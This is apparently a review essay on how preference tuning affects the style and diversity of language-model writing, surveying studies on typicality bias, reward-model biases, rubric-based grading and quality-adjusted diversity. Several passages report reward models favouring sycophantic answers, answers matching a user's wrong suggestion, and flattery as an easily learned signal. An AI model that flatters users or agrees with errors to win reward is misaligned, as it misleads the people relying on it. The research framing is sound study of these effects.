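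The measured bias would still affect the choice between stories that differ clearly in style. If one story is more predictable than another by 0.4 nats (units of natural-log probability) per token, its tokens are on average about 1.5 times as likely. With α = 0.57 it gets a bonus of 0.23 points, and at β = 0.1 its probability relative to the other story rises about tenfold. The bias would therefore push a model's prose towards predictable wording, but it might hardly affect the choice between two plots that are equally easy to predict. The 92/8 example fits short answers much better than long ones.

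Zhang and colleagues conclude that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse. Their evidence so far is a correlation in existing data and a derivation of what the bias would do. To show that the bias causes mode collapse, someone would have to tune two copies of a model on the same answers, one with the biased judgments and one with the bias removed, and compare the range of what they write.

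*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) comes closer to an experiment of this kind. It uses answers that people wrote, from StackExchange and a dataset called SHP, so model-written text can't explain the result. Training that weights all the answers equally teaches the model to imitate how people write. Giving more weight to the answers people preferred moves the model away from that and towards what people like to read. This confirms that preferences alone can pull a model away from ordinary human writing, though not necessarily towards the familiar.

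### What reward models overrate

Because RLHF relies on the reward model's scores, errors in those scores matter as much as the raters' tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores with raters' preferences on five features common in chatbot prose: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user).

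They tested each feature on 100 questions. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. In one exaggerated version, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided. For vagueness, the questions were about language research, and three of the researchers themselves were the judges. The table gives the average for four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data.

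| Exaggerated feature | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| List formatting | 89.5% | about as often |
| Sycophancy | somewhat less often than people | about 50% |

People disliked padding when it added nothing, but the reward models favoured it anyway. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs. People favoured lists as much as the reward models did. In a sample of the Skywork data, when only one of two answers used a list, the one with the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. A tuned model that answers everything in bullet points has learned what its raters wanted, at least when they saw one answer at a time.

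That last habit reduces variety across prompts. But not every bias in the table favours the familiar. Jargon is less typical than plain English, so a reward model that scores it too highly has some other fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't measure how varied a model's writing was after tuning.

The skew in the human data can be very small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies such slight skews. It also warns that correcting one bias tends to redirect training towards another. It describes earlier work in which two methods of removing length bias lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters had good reason to want a longer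 answer.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. The oldest favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. On questions they otherwise got right, all five still preferred a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user had suggested it. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure", so their scores would be little help to a writer who wanted a hesitant narrator.

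Fein and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to measuring typicality. They took 4,800 chatbot answers and measured how much likelier each one was under a given language model than under the others in a panel of ten. If reward models favour a particular model's style, scores should rise with that number. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in size and reaching 0.2 to 0.4 for a few models, and they were positive for some models and negative for others. Reward models thus favoured some models' styles and penalised others, rather than favouring familiar text in general. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a language model choose between answers in different languages, and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between the model's preference and how surprising the text was to it. Familiarity would account for at most a sixth of the variation, and the model was still biased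 between languages when the two answers were equally surprising.

Some of the familiarity bias in reward models may come from pretraining rather than from raters. A reward model is usually a language model with further training, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that it keeps some of the original model's biases. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models, differ in how they score words related to agency (acting for oneself) and communion (closeness to others). The probabilities of the underlying language models differ in the same way. Better raters would not necessarily remove a bias that comes from pretraining.

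### A practitioner's explanation

Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, blames the dull prose of tuned models on the practical conditions under which preference tuning is done. His essay *Why AI writing is mid*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, draws on experience and contains no measurements, but he identifies causes that a study of finished datasets would miss.

His simplest point is that preference training balances helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other goals against one another, and style tends to get low priority because it is harder to measure than any of them. Developers also optimise for the average user. Since people disagree about what good writing is, a quirk that delights some readers and annoys others does badly when everyone's preferences are pooled. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result about pooled judgments formalises this complaint.

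Lambert also thinks good writing is at a disadvantage because it takes longer to read. Most ChatGPT users want to extract information quickly, and the people who produce training data often earn a fixed amount per item, so a rich or complicated answer slows them down. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results fit this reasonably well. Their participants, who earned a dollar per submission, mostly rejected padding and overwhelmingly liked lists, and both preferences favour text that is quick to read. But people may have the same preferences when nobody is paying them, and only a comparison of different pay schemes could show whether pay makes a difference.

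Lambert adds that training picks up easy signals, such as length and flattery, more readily than good prose. He also sees an obstacle in developers training models to stay neutral on sensitive topics, because he believes the best writing states its opinions openly. He thinks Microsoft's original Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which users quickly provoked into alarming outbursts, was probably the best writer relative to its intelligence.

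Lambert's complaint is mainly about voice, and he doesn't claim that developers are making a mistake. Base models can write well but not reliably, no company will give up performance in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, and he says literary writing would be worse for most of what he uses AI for.

There is some evidence for his point about pooled preferences. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human judgments for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and people often disagreed about which answer was better. It also collected ratings of individual answers from 25 people and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched the ratings noticeably less well for answers that people disagreed about and for answers of similar quality. Correlations shrink when the items being compared differ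 less, which explains part of this drop. Even so, when a reward model gives different scores to two equally popular answers, it creates the kind of accidental gap that a small β magnifies.

### The same models as writers and as judges

If tuning gives a model the raters' supposed preference for familiar text, the model might also show that preference when it judges stories it didn't write. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Each copy, including the base model, wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

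The models' stories became more predictable after tuning. Each copy wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, one of which asked for a story about the last phone call ever made. Nik Khah and Bahreini used the other family's base model to measure the average surprise per token, in nats. After tuning, it was 7.0% to 9.2% lower for OLMo-2's stories and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr's.

The timing fits poorly with the view that preferences caused the fall. Nearly all of it came with SFT, before either family was trained on preference pairs, and DPO then reversed a little of it. A second measure compares how predictable a story is to the family's final model and to its base model. By this measure, the stories grew more familiar at each step from base to SFT to DPO, for all ten prompts. So DPO seems to have moved the writing further towards a house style without making it more predictable to an outsider.

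Base models can't be relied on to follow instructions, so Nik Khah and Bahreini did not ask the judges for written verdicts. They showed each judge 200 pairs of stories labelled A and B, each pair followed by the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response", and recorded the probabilities the judge gave to A and B as the next token. In a second version, they asked which was "better". They averaged over both display orders and estimated how far the choice moved towards a story as that story became more predictable, with length held fixed.

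As a reliability check, the judges compared real stories with the same words in random order. When asked which was better, every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time. The table shows how often the judges chose it under each question.

| Stage of the judge | "More creative", OLMo-2 | "More creative", Zephyr | "Better", OLMo-2 | "Better", Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 95% | 88% | 100% | 97% |
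| After SFT | 47% | 13% | 97% | 88% |
| After DPO | 47% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| After a last stage (OLMo-2 only) | 48% | – | 98% | – |

Asking which text was "more creative" no longer worked once the models had been through SFT. The trained OLMo-2 judges mostly answered A regardless of the order of the texts. Zephyr's SFT judge confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think the model treated "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. A laboratory that used such a model to reward originality would be rewarding noise, the opposite of the failure that a typicality bias predicts.

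On the more reliable question of which story was better, training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. No trained judge favoured the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did. With only ten prompts the estimates are uncertain, and the true increase could be as large as 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already favoured the predictable story by about 2.6 points, so training could have doubled that preference without the study detecting it. Zephyr's estimates leaned slightly the other way. Training did lead judges in both families to give more weight to length and display order when asked which story was more creative.

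The design has a serious weakness, which Nik Khah and Bahreini acknowledge. The two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training, and models from later stages write more predictably. A judge that dislikes predictable text but likes the polish of later stages could therefore look neutral. To isolate the effect of predictability, they tried to build pairs of equally good stories from one model, Zephyr's final version, that differed only in predictability. Asking for an improbable story didn't make the result less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 did, but it also made some stories incoherent. One treated a river's absence from a map as strange, although the river had not existed for centuries. Choosing the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories also produced flawed ones. Too many stories failed the quality standard set in advance, so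 no judge saw these pairs.

The study offers little direct evidence about human raters. Its only human readers were Nik Khah and Bahreini themselves, who read eight of the follow-up pairs without knowing which story was which and thought the more predictable one better in six. That resembles a typicality bias, but preferring a story that makes sense is not a bias, and three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. Only one of the more predictable stories scored as badly, and it read fluently but seemed to miss its prompt. The HelpSteer estimate has the same problem, since some of the improbable answers may simply have been worse.

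The sizes of the two effects can still be compared roughly. When raters are close to evenly split, an α of 0.57 means that each extra nat per token of predictability raises a text's chance of winning by about 14 percentage points. For an average pair in the story study, this is about six points. If tuning had passed a bias of this size on to the judges in full, their preferences should have moved by more than 2.7 points, the largest shift consistent with the data. Full transfer therefore looks unlikely in these two families, assuming that the bias in ratings of chatbot answers carries over to stories.

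But a model can learn to write like the answers that raters favoured without applying the same standard when asked to judge writing. These judges were also prompted language models, not reward models. A reward model learns its scores directly from comparisons, so it could absorb a bias that a prompted model doesn't show. The raters themselves remain largely untested on fiction. A fair test would need unpredictable but coherent stories, and Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest taking them from a stronger model or from human writers, with human ratings of their quality.

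## The view that written criteria miss part of what readers value

Readers may judge stories well, but developers may lose part of what readers value when they write those standards down. Many developers now ask a language model to grade answers, instead of asking people to compare them, and give it a rubric (a list of criteria) or a "constitution" (a longer statement of principles). If part of what makes a story good is hard to put into words, training on these grades will reward stories for meeting the written criteria but not for their other qualities.

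### Older arguments about what words can carry

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that he could know how to ride a bicycle without being able to tell anyone how he kept his balance. He later summarised the idea as "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example that people can recognise a face in a crowd without knowing how they do it.

Polanyi's explanation is based on attention. A cyclist relies on small shifts of weight while attending to the road, and a reader might similarly rely on the rhythm of a sentence while attending to a character's grief. Polanyi argued that people cannot describe what they know only by relying on it, and that a detail loses its meaning once it takes up their whole attention. If he was right, a judge who grades rhythm, imagery and dialogue separately leaves something out and also reads differently from an ordinary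 reader.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides it into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, belongs to the body and brain, and scientists could in principle work it out. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. For example, people learn the unwritten rules of their language by living among others who use and keep changing it. Collins calls this kind the one real mystery left. Knowing which endings feel fresh is probably collective, since it depends on what everyone else has been writing. A rubric that described fresh endings would therefore soon go out of date.

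Literary critics made a related argument about the content of a poem. In *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, a chapter of a 1947 book, Brooks describes a poem as "an experience rather than any mere statement about experience". He argues that a poem works out its tensions over time, as a play does, so a summary of its message doesn't capture the poem. He compares the phrases "So wore the night" and "Thus night passed", which share less meaning than either has on its own. A common reply is that a paraphrase can restate many of a poem's thoughts, and that nobody expects it to be as beautiful.

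Brooks's argument doesn't show that rubrics fail, because a judge with a rubric still reads the whole story. Some of what a summary loses is also easy to write into the criteria, such as an ending that leaves a quarrel unresolved. His remark about common denominators is more relevant. A criterion that fits thousands of good stories has to describe something they share, so it can't cover a detail that belongs to only one, such as the green paint on the ladder in the earlier example.

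### Three predictors of the same verdicts

To measure this, Spangher and colleagues gathered 317 million existing judgments on 2.8 million texts from seven fields (mathematics, software, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour) and built 42 prediction tasks from them. Most of the judgments, about 219 million, are reactions to news organisations' tweets. The main fiction task uses 96,000 stories and 5.7 million votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts.

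For each task they compared programs, written criteria and a model trained directly on the texts. Most of the criteria came from automatic searches. In one method, a language model read texts with their verdicts and proposed criteria that might explain the verdicts. It then read the texts whose verdicts those criteria failed to predict and proposed more. Another language model read each text in full and scored it on every criterion, and a trained model combined the scores into one prediction. The best criteria for stories were ones a writing teacher might endorse: deliberate contrasts of image and tone, sentences that read smoothly aloud, and small tensions that keep people reading.

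The directly trained model, which Spangher and colleagues call the full model, was an 8-billion-parameter Llama. It received each text along with its criterion scores, so it should predict at least as well as the criteria alone. The important result is how much better it predicts.

They measured accuracy by AUC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen well-received text above a randomly chosen less well-received one. Guessing gives 0.5. On story upvotes, 144 written criteria reached 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792. In a hundred such pairs, the criteria would get about 67 right and the full model about 79. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

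(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

and the other 43% is the articulability gap for this task. Fiction and academic peer review had the largest gaps of the seven fields, at 34% to 39% of predictable preference. In code, mathematics, law and journalism the figure was 15% or less overall, although single tasks in mathematics and coding reached 26% and 28%. Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. But criteria such as misdirection carried about 85% of what anyone could predict about votes on Reddit jokes.

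### Missing criteria and spurious cues

The gap would be too large if the searches had missed important criteria. On story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at 0.668. To estimate what further searching could add, Spangher and colleagues borrowed capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. If most of the fish in a net already carry a tag from an earlier catch, there are probably few untagged fish left in the lake. The corresponding bound for criteria is

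value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the improvement from the latest round of searching and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If a round adds 0.004 to the AUC and a fifth of its proposals are new, all further rounds together should add at most 0.004 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.001. This assumes that searches tend to find valuable criteria before minor ones. Spangher and colleagues checked the bound by cutting seven searches short at 30 points, and the later gains always stayed within it. One rare criterion could still have escaped. To close the gap on stories, however, it would have to add about 0.12 by itself, twice as much as the last 136 criteria added together.

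Poor judging also seems to explain little of the gap. Improving the wording of the criteria added at most 0.05 on any task, and extrapolating to an ideal judge changed the result by at most 0.031. Writing separate criteria for different kinds of story left the gap almost unchanged. The part of the full model's score that the criteria could not reproduce accounted for 85% of the gap, so the model was doing more than combining the same criteria in a better way.

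The full model may instead have learned cues that have nothing to do with quality, such as traces of the time of day when a story appeared. Spangher and colleagues looked for such cues in several ways. They scrambled the texts to see whether a prediction survived. They also checked whether a feature seemed to matter only because it occurred alongside something else. For example, if horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more votes, readers will seem to prefer the first person even if they don't. To test their procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the procedure detected it.

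Removing 70 spurious cues from the story task lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05, and it was approaching 0.73. At that value, its lead over the criteria's ceiling of 0.668 would be 0.06, about half the original gap. These two values imply an unwritten share of about 27% for this task, compared with the 34% to 43% estimated by Spangher and colleagues, although the same correction may also lower the criteria's score. The gap seems to be real, but comparing 0.67 with 0.79 probably overstates it.

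### Whose preferences resist a list

The gap between what written criteria captured and what could be predicted about preferences varied with who was judging. Criteria captured 57% of the predictable preference in readers' votes on stories, but experts' best-of lists showed no gap. Academic papers followed the same pattern with smaller differences, as criteria captured 64% of what could be predicted about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Across 28 tasks, gaps tended to be larger where more people judged each text, with a correlation of 0.46.

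Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, since large groups can share norms that nobody has written down. It fits less well with the common belief that connoisseurs have the taste that is hardest to explain. Editors may rely on standards that workshops and magazines teach openly, and crowds may also respond to things nobody would list as merits, some of which the tests for spurious cues may have missed. The evidence is stronger for an unwritten taste shared by a community of readers than for an unwritten standard of literary excellence.

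Two people then examined 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly and the criteria did not. They most often noticed clear writing, a twist, or novelty. These qualities all have names, so the criteria probably included the word "novel", but the judge had no way to apply it. A model trained on tens of thousands of stories from one forum has learned how often kind-hearted necromancers appear there, which a judge cannot tell from a single story. Spangher and colleagues reasonably count this knowledge as part of learning a culture, but lacking it is a more ordinary deficit than the one Polanyi described.

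The gap also depends on how it was measured. No novelist or editor wrote a rubric for the study, and a language model did all the scoring. A rubric written and applied by specialists might capture more. This is one reason Spangher and colleagues are cautious about calling the gap tacit knowledge.

### When each predictor picks a favourite

A developer who trains on a reward cares most about which texts it ranks first. For prompts with several human-written stories, Spangher and colleagues compared each predictor's first choice with the readers'. The full model's first choice matched the readers' more often than the criteria's did, by 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 10.7). When the two predictors' first choices differed, readers preferred the full model's about three times for every two times they preferred the criteria's. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

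Spangher and colleagues then used both predictors, the full model and the written criteria, to rank responses to each prompt. Three language models wrote responses under six sets of instructions, including "write like a human" and a request for polished literary prose, and the pool also included real human responses. On average, the full model's top-ranked text stood at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked text stood at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. They conclude that choosing by written criteria loses quality that the criteria don't capture, whereas choosing by the full model keeps most of what the criteria reward.

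For a prompt about a necromancer, the written criteria and the full model ranked different stories first out of 22. The criteria's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue, full marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. The two invented ladder scenes differ in much the same way. But voice was already among the written criteria, so at least part of the disagreement is about how much weight it deserves.

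The asymmetry is weaker evidence than the example. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, each predictor's favourite would on average rank equally high in the other's ranking, however much the criteria missed. The difference between 0.7 and 0.6 must therefore come from the shape of the score distributions, such as many stories scoring near the top of the criteria's scale. In the necromancer case, each predictor ranked the other's favourite about tenth. No readers judged the generated stories, so the experiment cannot show which favourites were better. No one trained a language model on either reward.

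### Reward models that reason in words

One benchmark seems to show that judges that have to explain their choices have an advantage, whereas they should be at a disadvantage if the unwritten part of quality matters. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to product reviews. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The team removed texts with serious errors of grammar or fact and tried to match each pair for length, so that the two texts would differ only in subjective quality. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts, and a pair was included only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better.

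Four ordinary reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, barely above chance. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning first, reached 81.8%. Ying and colleagues infer that judging subjective quality may require intermediate reasoning.

The comparison overstates the advantage of reasoning because it sets an average against the best result. The 81.8% is one model's score on the English pairs. The team tested three reasoning reward models in both languages, and their six scores average 64.6%. Another of the three, also built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese. These two models differ by 25 points in English, about twice the average difference between reasoning and ordinary reward models. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those with built-in reasoning did no better than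 the others.

The ordinary models' average also probably contains a copying error, because two models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same overall average. Leaving one out raises the mean only to 53.5%, which does not change the main point. The texts were also only loosely matched for length. In English, preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790.

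The annotators' instructions matter more to the articulability view than any of this. The annotators spent eight hours learning to apply a written rubric. Its criteria included whether a narrative had a clear beginning, development, climax and conclusion, and whether a story showed its events through action and detail instead of telling the reader about them. A model that reasons in words could partly reconstruct such a rubric. Its success would then show that it can recover written standards, but would be little evidence about unwritten ones.

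### Learning from votes on stories

Like Spangher and colleagues' fiction task, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes from r/WritingPrompts, which readers cast without a rubric. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt and kept a pair only if the more popular story had appeared later, so it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. They also balanced the pairs for length. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs posted before 2023 and tested them on 2,480 later ones.

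An ordinary reward model built on Llama 8B chose the more popular story 78% of the time. Another kind, which answers "A" or "B" without explanation, did equally well, but training it to write out reasons before answering reduced its accuracy to 72%. Polanyi might have predicted this, since giving reasons directs attention to separate features. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to reason from examples written by GPT-4.1. Larger reasoning models were also more accurate, so limited ability may explain part of the drop.

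LitBench and *Beyond Correctness* therefore need not conflict. Reasoning in words helped some models match annotators who had been taught a rubric, and it hurt models that were learning from the votes of readers without a rubric. The articulability view predicts this pattern, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that view. Nobody has trained the same reasoning and non-reasoning models on both annotator judgments and reader votes.

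The part of readers' preferences that written criteria miss also looks smaller in LitBench. Given only a short prompt, the best chatbot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, which is 23 points above chance. The trained models were 28 points above chance, so the prompted judge recovered about four fifths of the learnable preference. The 144 criteria in Spangher and colleagues' study recovered 57%. The two studies used different pairs and judges, but a general instruction to a strong model may capture more of readers' taste than a long list of separate criteria does.

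A third benchmark presents four stories at a time, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that general reward models picked the preferred story in 14.9% to 49.7% of 1,133 cases. A model that scores well below 25% has learned to favor stories that the people and models who made the choices did not prefer. The general reward models whose results the team broke down by author also did worse when a human wrote the preferred story and machines wrote the others.

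Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Readership figures determined which story counted as better in some pairs, and a language model chose in others. In other pairs, the team assumed that a human's story was better than a machine's rewrite of it. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, up from 53.5% before this training.

| Test | Source of the verdicts | General reward models | Best prompted judge | Best model trained for stories |
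|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Readers' votes | – | 73% | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Annotators using a rubric | 46.8–62.6%; 50.3–81.8% when reasoning in words | 68.7% | – |
| StoryRMB, from *StoryAlign* (chance is 25%) | Language models' scores on five criteria, with human checks | 14.9–49.7% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

StoryReward's result shows that training on stories helps, but it is poor evidence that readers value something written criteria miss. Four language models first scored the candidates for coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance. People checked the resulting choices, but they ranked the stories themselves only when the models disagreed strongly. A reward model could therefore do well on this test by learning to apply those five written criteria.

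In a second experiment, which relied more on human readers, a Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. People ranked the stories, and several reward models each picked one. People ranked StoryReward's pick above those of five general reward models 68% to 75% of the time, and below them 14% to 26% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also gave their vote-trained reward model a harder test, using machine-written stories. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the model's highest- and lowest-rated stories. The workers chose the top-rated story 57% of the time and the bottom-rated one 41% of the time, a small difference for the best and worst of 64. A reward model can evidently learn a community's taste in human writing but apply only part of it to machine-written stories.

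### Choices, rubrics and requests for helpfulness

Despite these results, preference tuning may still capture qualities that written criteria miss, because the Bradley–Terry method needs only a record of which text won. If readers consistently choose stories for a reason that none of them could explain, the winning stories may still contain a pattern that a reward model can learn. In both LitBench and the study by Spangher and colleagues, which used votes from the same forum, an 8-billion-parameter model captured readers' preferences better than written criteria or a prompted judge. The loss would occur earlier, when a developer chooses the raters and decides what to ask them for.

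A rubric is the clearest case because it can reward only the listed qualities that the judge detects. That may do little harm when someone uses the rubric to weed out bad stories. Training has a much stronger effect because it repeatedly shifts the model towards whatever raises the score, even slightly. Training a story model on the criteria in the necromancer example would strongly encourage escalation and payoff but do little to preserve an ambiguity that didn't raise the score.

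Raters who compare whole answers could pass on tastes they cannot explain, but the question they are asked may prevent this. Under InstructGPT's customer-assistant standard, a rater who admired the odder of two stories had a reason to choose the other one. Spangher and colleagues cite evidence that people who know they are being observed tend to fall back on preferences they can state, so they favour learning from judgments people made for their own purposes over commissioning more comparisons.

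Such verdicts are also slanted. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are reportedly disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. When they read 50 pairs from their data, they found that the winning stories often had a twist or a surprising joke. A reward model trained on those votes might well learn what makes a twist satisfying. But a language model tuned to raise its score could put a twist in every story, because the objective concentrates probability on whatever scores highest, whether or not anyone can describe it. Training on better verdicts could therefore restore a quality that rubrics leave out and still reduce the variety of plots.

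To test whether tuning on rubrics removes qualities the rubrics leave out, researchers could tune one copy of a model on the written criteria and another on the full model's scores, starting from the same point and with equally strong penalties. They would then ask readers which stories they prefer and measure how much the stories differ. Spangher and colleagues leave such a training run to future work. Until someone does it, the claim that rubrics have this effect on models' writing rests on how predictors rank finished texts.

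## The view that the loss is overstated

Sceptics doubt that preference tuning removes much variety worth having. They argue that much of the lost variety was bad output, that the size of the loss depends on how it is measured, and that nobody can call a model too uniform without saying how varied it should be.

### Counting only the outputs worth keeping

Random strings of words would score very well on most measures of variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore proposed a quality-adjusted measure of diversity that counts variety only among outputs good enough to use. They tested it mainly on computer programs, because a machine can check whether a program works and what it does.

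They took 108 problems from programming competitions and removed the goal from each. What remained was a description of some input, such as a list of entries with four numbers each, and a request for a function that processes it in any way the model likes. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was good enough if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results for all the test inputs, however different the code looked. The score is

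number of different behaviours among working programs / number of programs written

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write ten programs for one prompt. Three of the base model's programs work, and each does something different. Nine of the tuned model's programs work. Four do one thing, two do another, and the remaining three each do something different.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
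|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 3 | 9 |
| Different behaviours among them | 3 | 5 |
| Quality-adjusted diversity | 3/10 = 0.3 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Pairs of working programs that behave differently | 3 of 3 (100%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The tuned model repeats itself more, as the last row shows, but someone who asks for ten programs gets five usable ideas from it and only three from the base model.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, where preference-tuned models had higher quality-adjusted diversity than both their base models and models that had been through SFT alone. The gain over SFT averaged 0.77 standard deviations. Most of it came from models tuned with reinforcement learning, since the gain from DPO was only 0.39 and could have been chance. Among working programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models, but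 they wrote so many more working programs that the number of distinct ones was still higher.

This result depends on a fixed number of attempts. In the example, the base model would need about 30 attempts to produce nine working programs, and if those stayed as varied as the first three, the user would have nine ideas instead of five. The extra attempts are worthwhile when a computer can discard the failures in seconds, but not for stories, because somebody has to read all 30.

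Shypula and colleagues also tested models on 100 story prompts. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each story's quality and how much pairs of stories differed in concept and theme. The quality-adjusted score is each pair's difference multiplied by both stories' quality ratings. The team reports that preference tuning clearly beat SFT on this score too, but the raw results in their appendix don't support this. The table shows averages over three prompt formats for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and its tuned versions. All scores are out of 100.

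| Stage | Quality | Difference between stories | Quality-adjusted diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| After SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| After DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

SFT doubled the score. DPO then raised quality by half but cut the difference between stories by nearly half, which left the score about the same. In the other three sizes and generations of Llama, the scores after SFT and after DPO were also within about one point. Meta's own chat versions of the four models scored below their base models, although the judge gave most of their stories such low marks that the prompts may not have suited these models. The sceptics therefore have a good case when models write programs. For stories, the evidence supports tuning over no tuning, but it doesn't show that preference tuning adds usable variety beyond what SFT provides.

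### Several answers in one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) had argued earlier, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, that longer answers still contained some of the missing variety. They asked Llama 2 and its chat version, both with 7 billion parameters, 484 open-ended questions and drew five answers per question from each. Most were disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and some asked for advice, for example on managing time.

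On the disputed questions, the chat model's five answers shared about twice as many of their words as the base model's did, and they were about eleven times as long. Most base answers took one side, but one might say yes, another no, and a third might consist of stray computer data. The chat answers mostly presented both sides, without stray data.

Lake and colleagues tested whether anything useful had disappeared by having GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how fully a chat answer covered its content. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. The team concluded that tuning had mostly discarded bad material and combined the rest into single answers. They describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

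Combining several views in one answer helps someone who wants information and reads only that answer. But five people who ask the chat model all get much the same balanced essay, whereas answers from the base model may leave them with different opinions to argue about. Combining also doesn't work for fiction. A story about estranged brothers can't both reconcile them and part them for good, and a longer reconciliation doesn't help a reader who wanted the parting.

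Another of their results suggests that better answers need not be as uniform as the chat model's. When Lake and colleagues put three example answers in the base model's prompt, its helpfulness on the disputed questions rose from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, and word overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.23. The chat model scored 4.8 for helpfulness and 0.36 for overlap. The examples therefore produced about 70% of the chat model's gain in helpfulness with about a third of its added overlap. The chat answers were about twice as long as the prompted ones, which may account for some of their extra overlap.

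### Who decides what is good enough

A quality-adjusted measure is only as fair as its test of quality. The test for programs is not biased against odd ones, because any program that runs passes. But the standard is so low that a function that ignored its input and always returned 7 would pass and count as one more behaviour.

A test for stories has to involve taste. Suppose two of a base model's ten stories are strange but good, and the judge gives strange stories low ratings. If tuning makes such stories disappear, a quality-adjusted measure will count the loss as the removal of failures. This is a real risk with the judges now in use, because Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and chatbots acting as judges both matched average human ratings less well on answers that divided people. Strange but good stories are likely to be among those answers.

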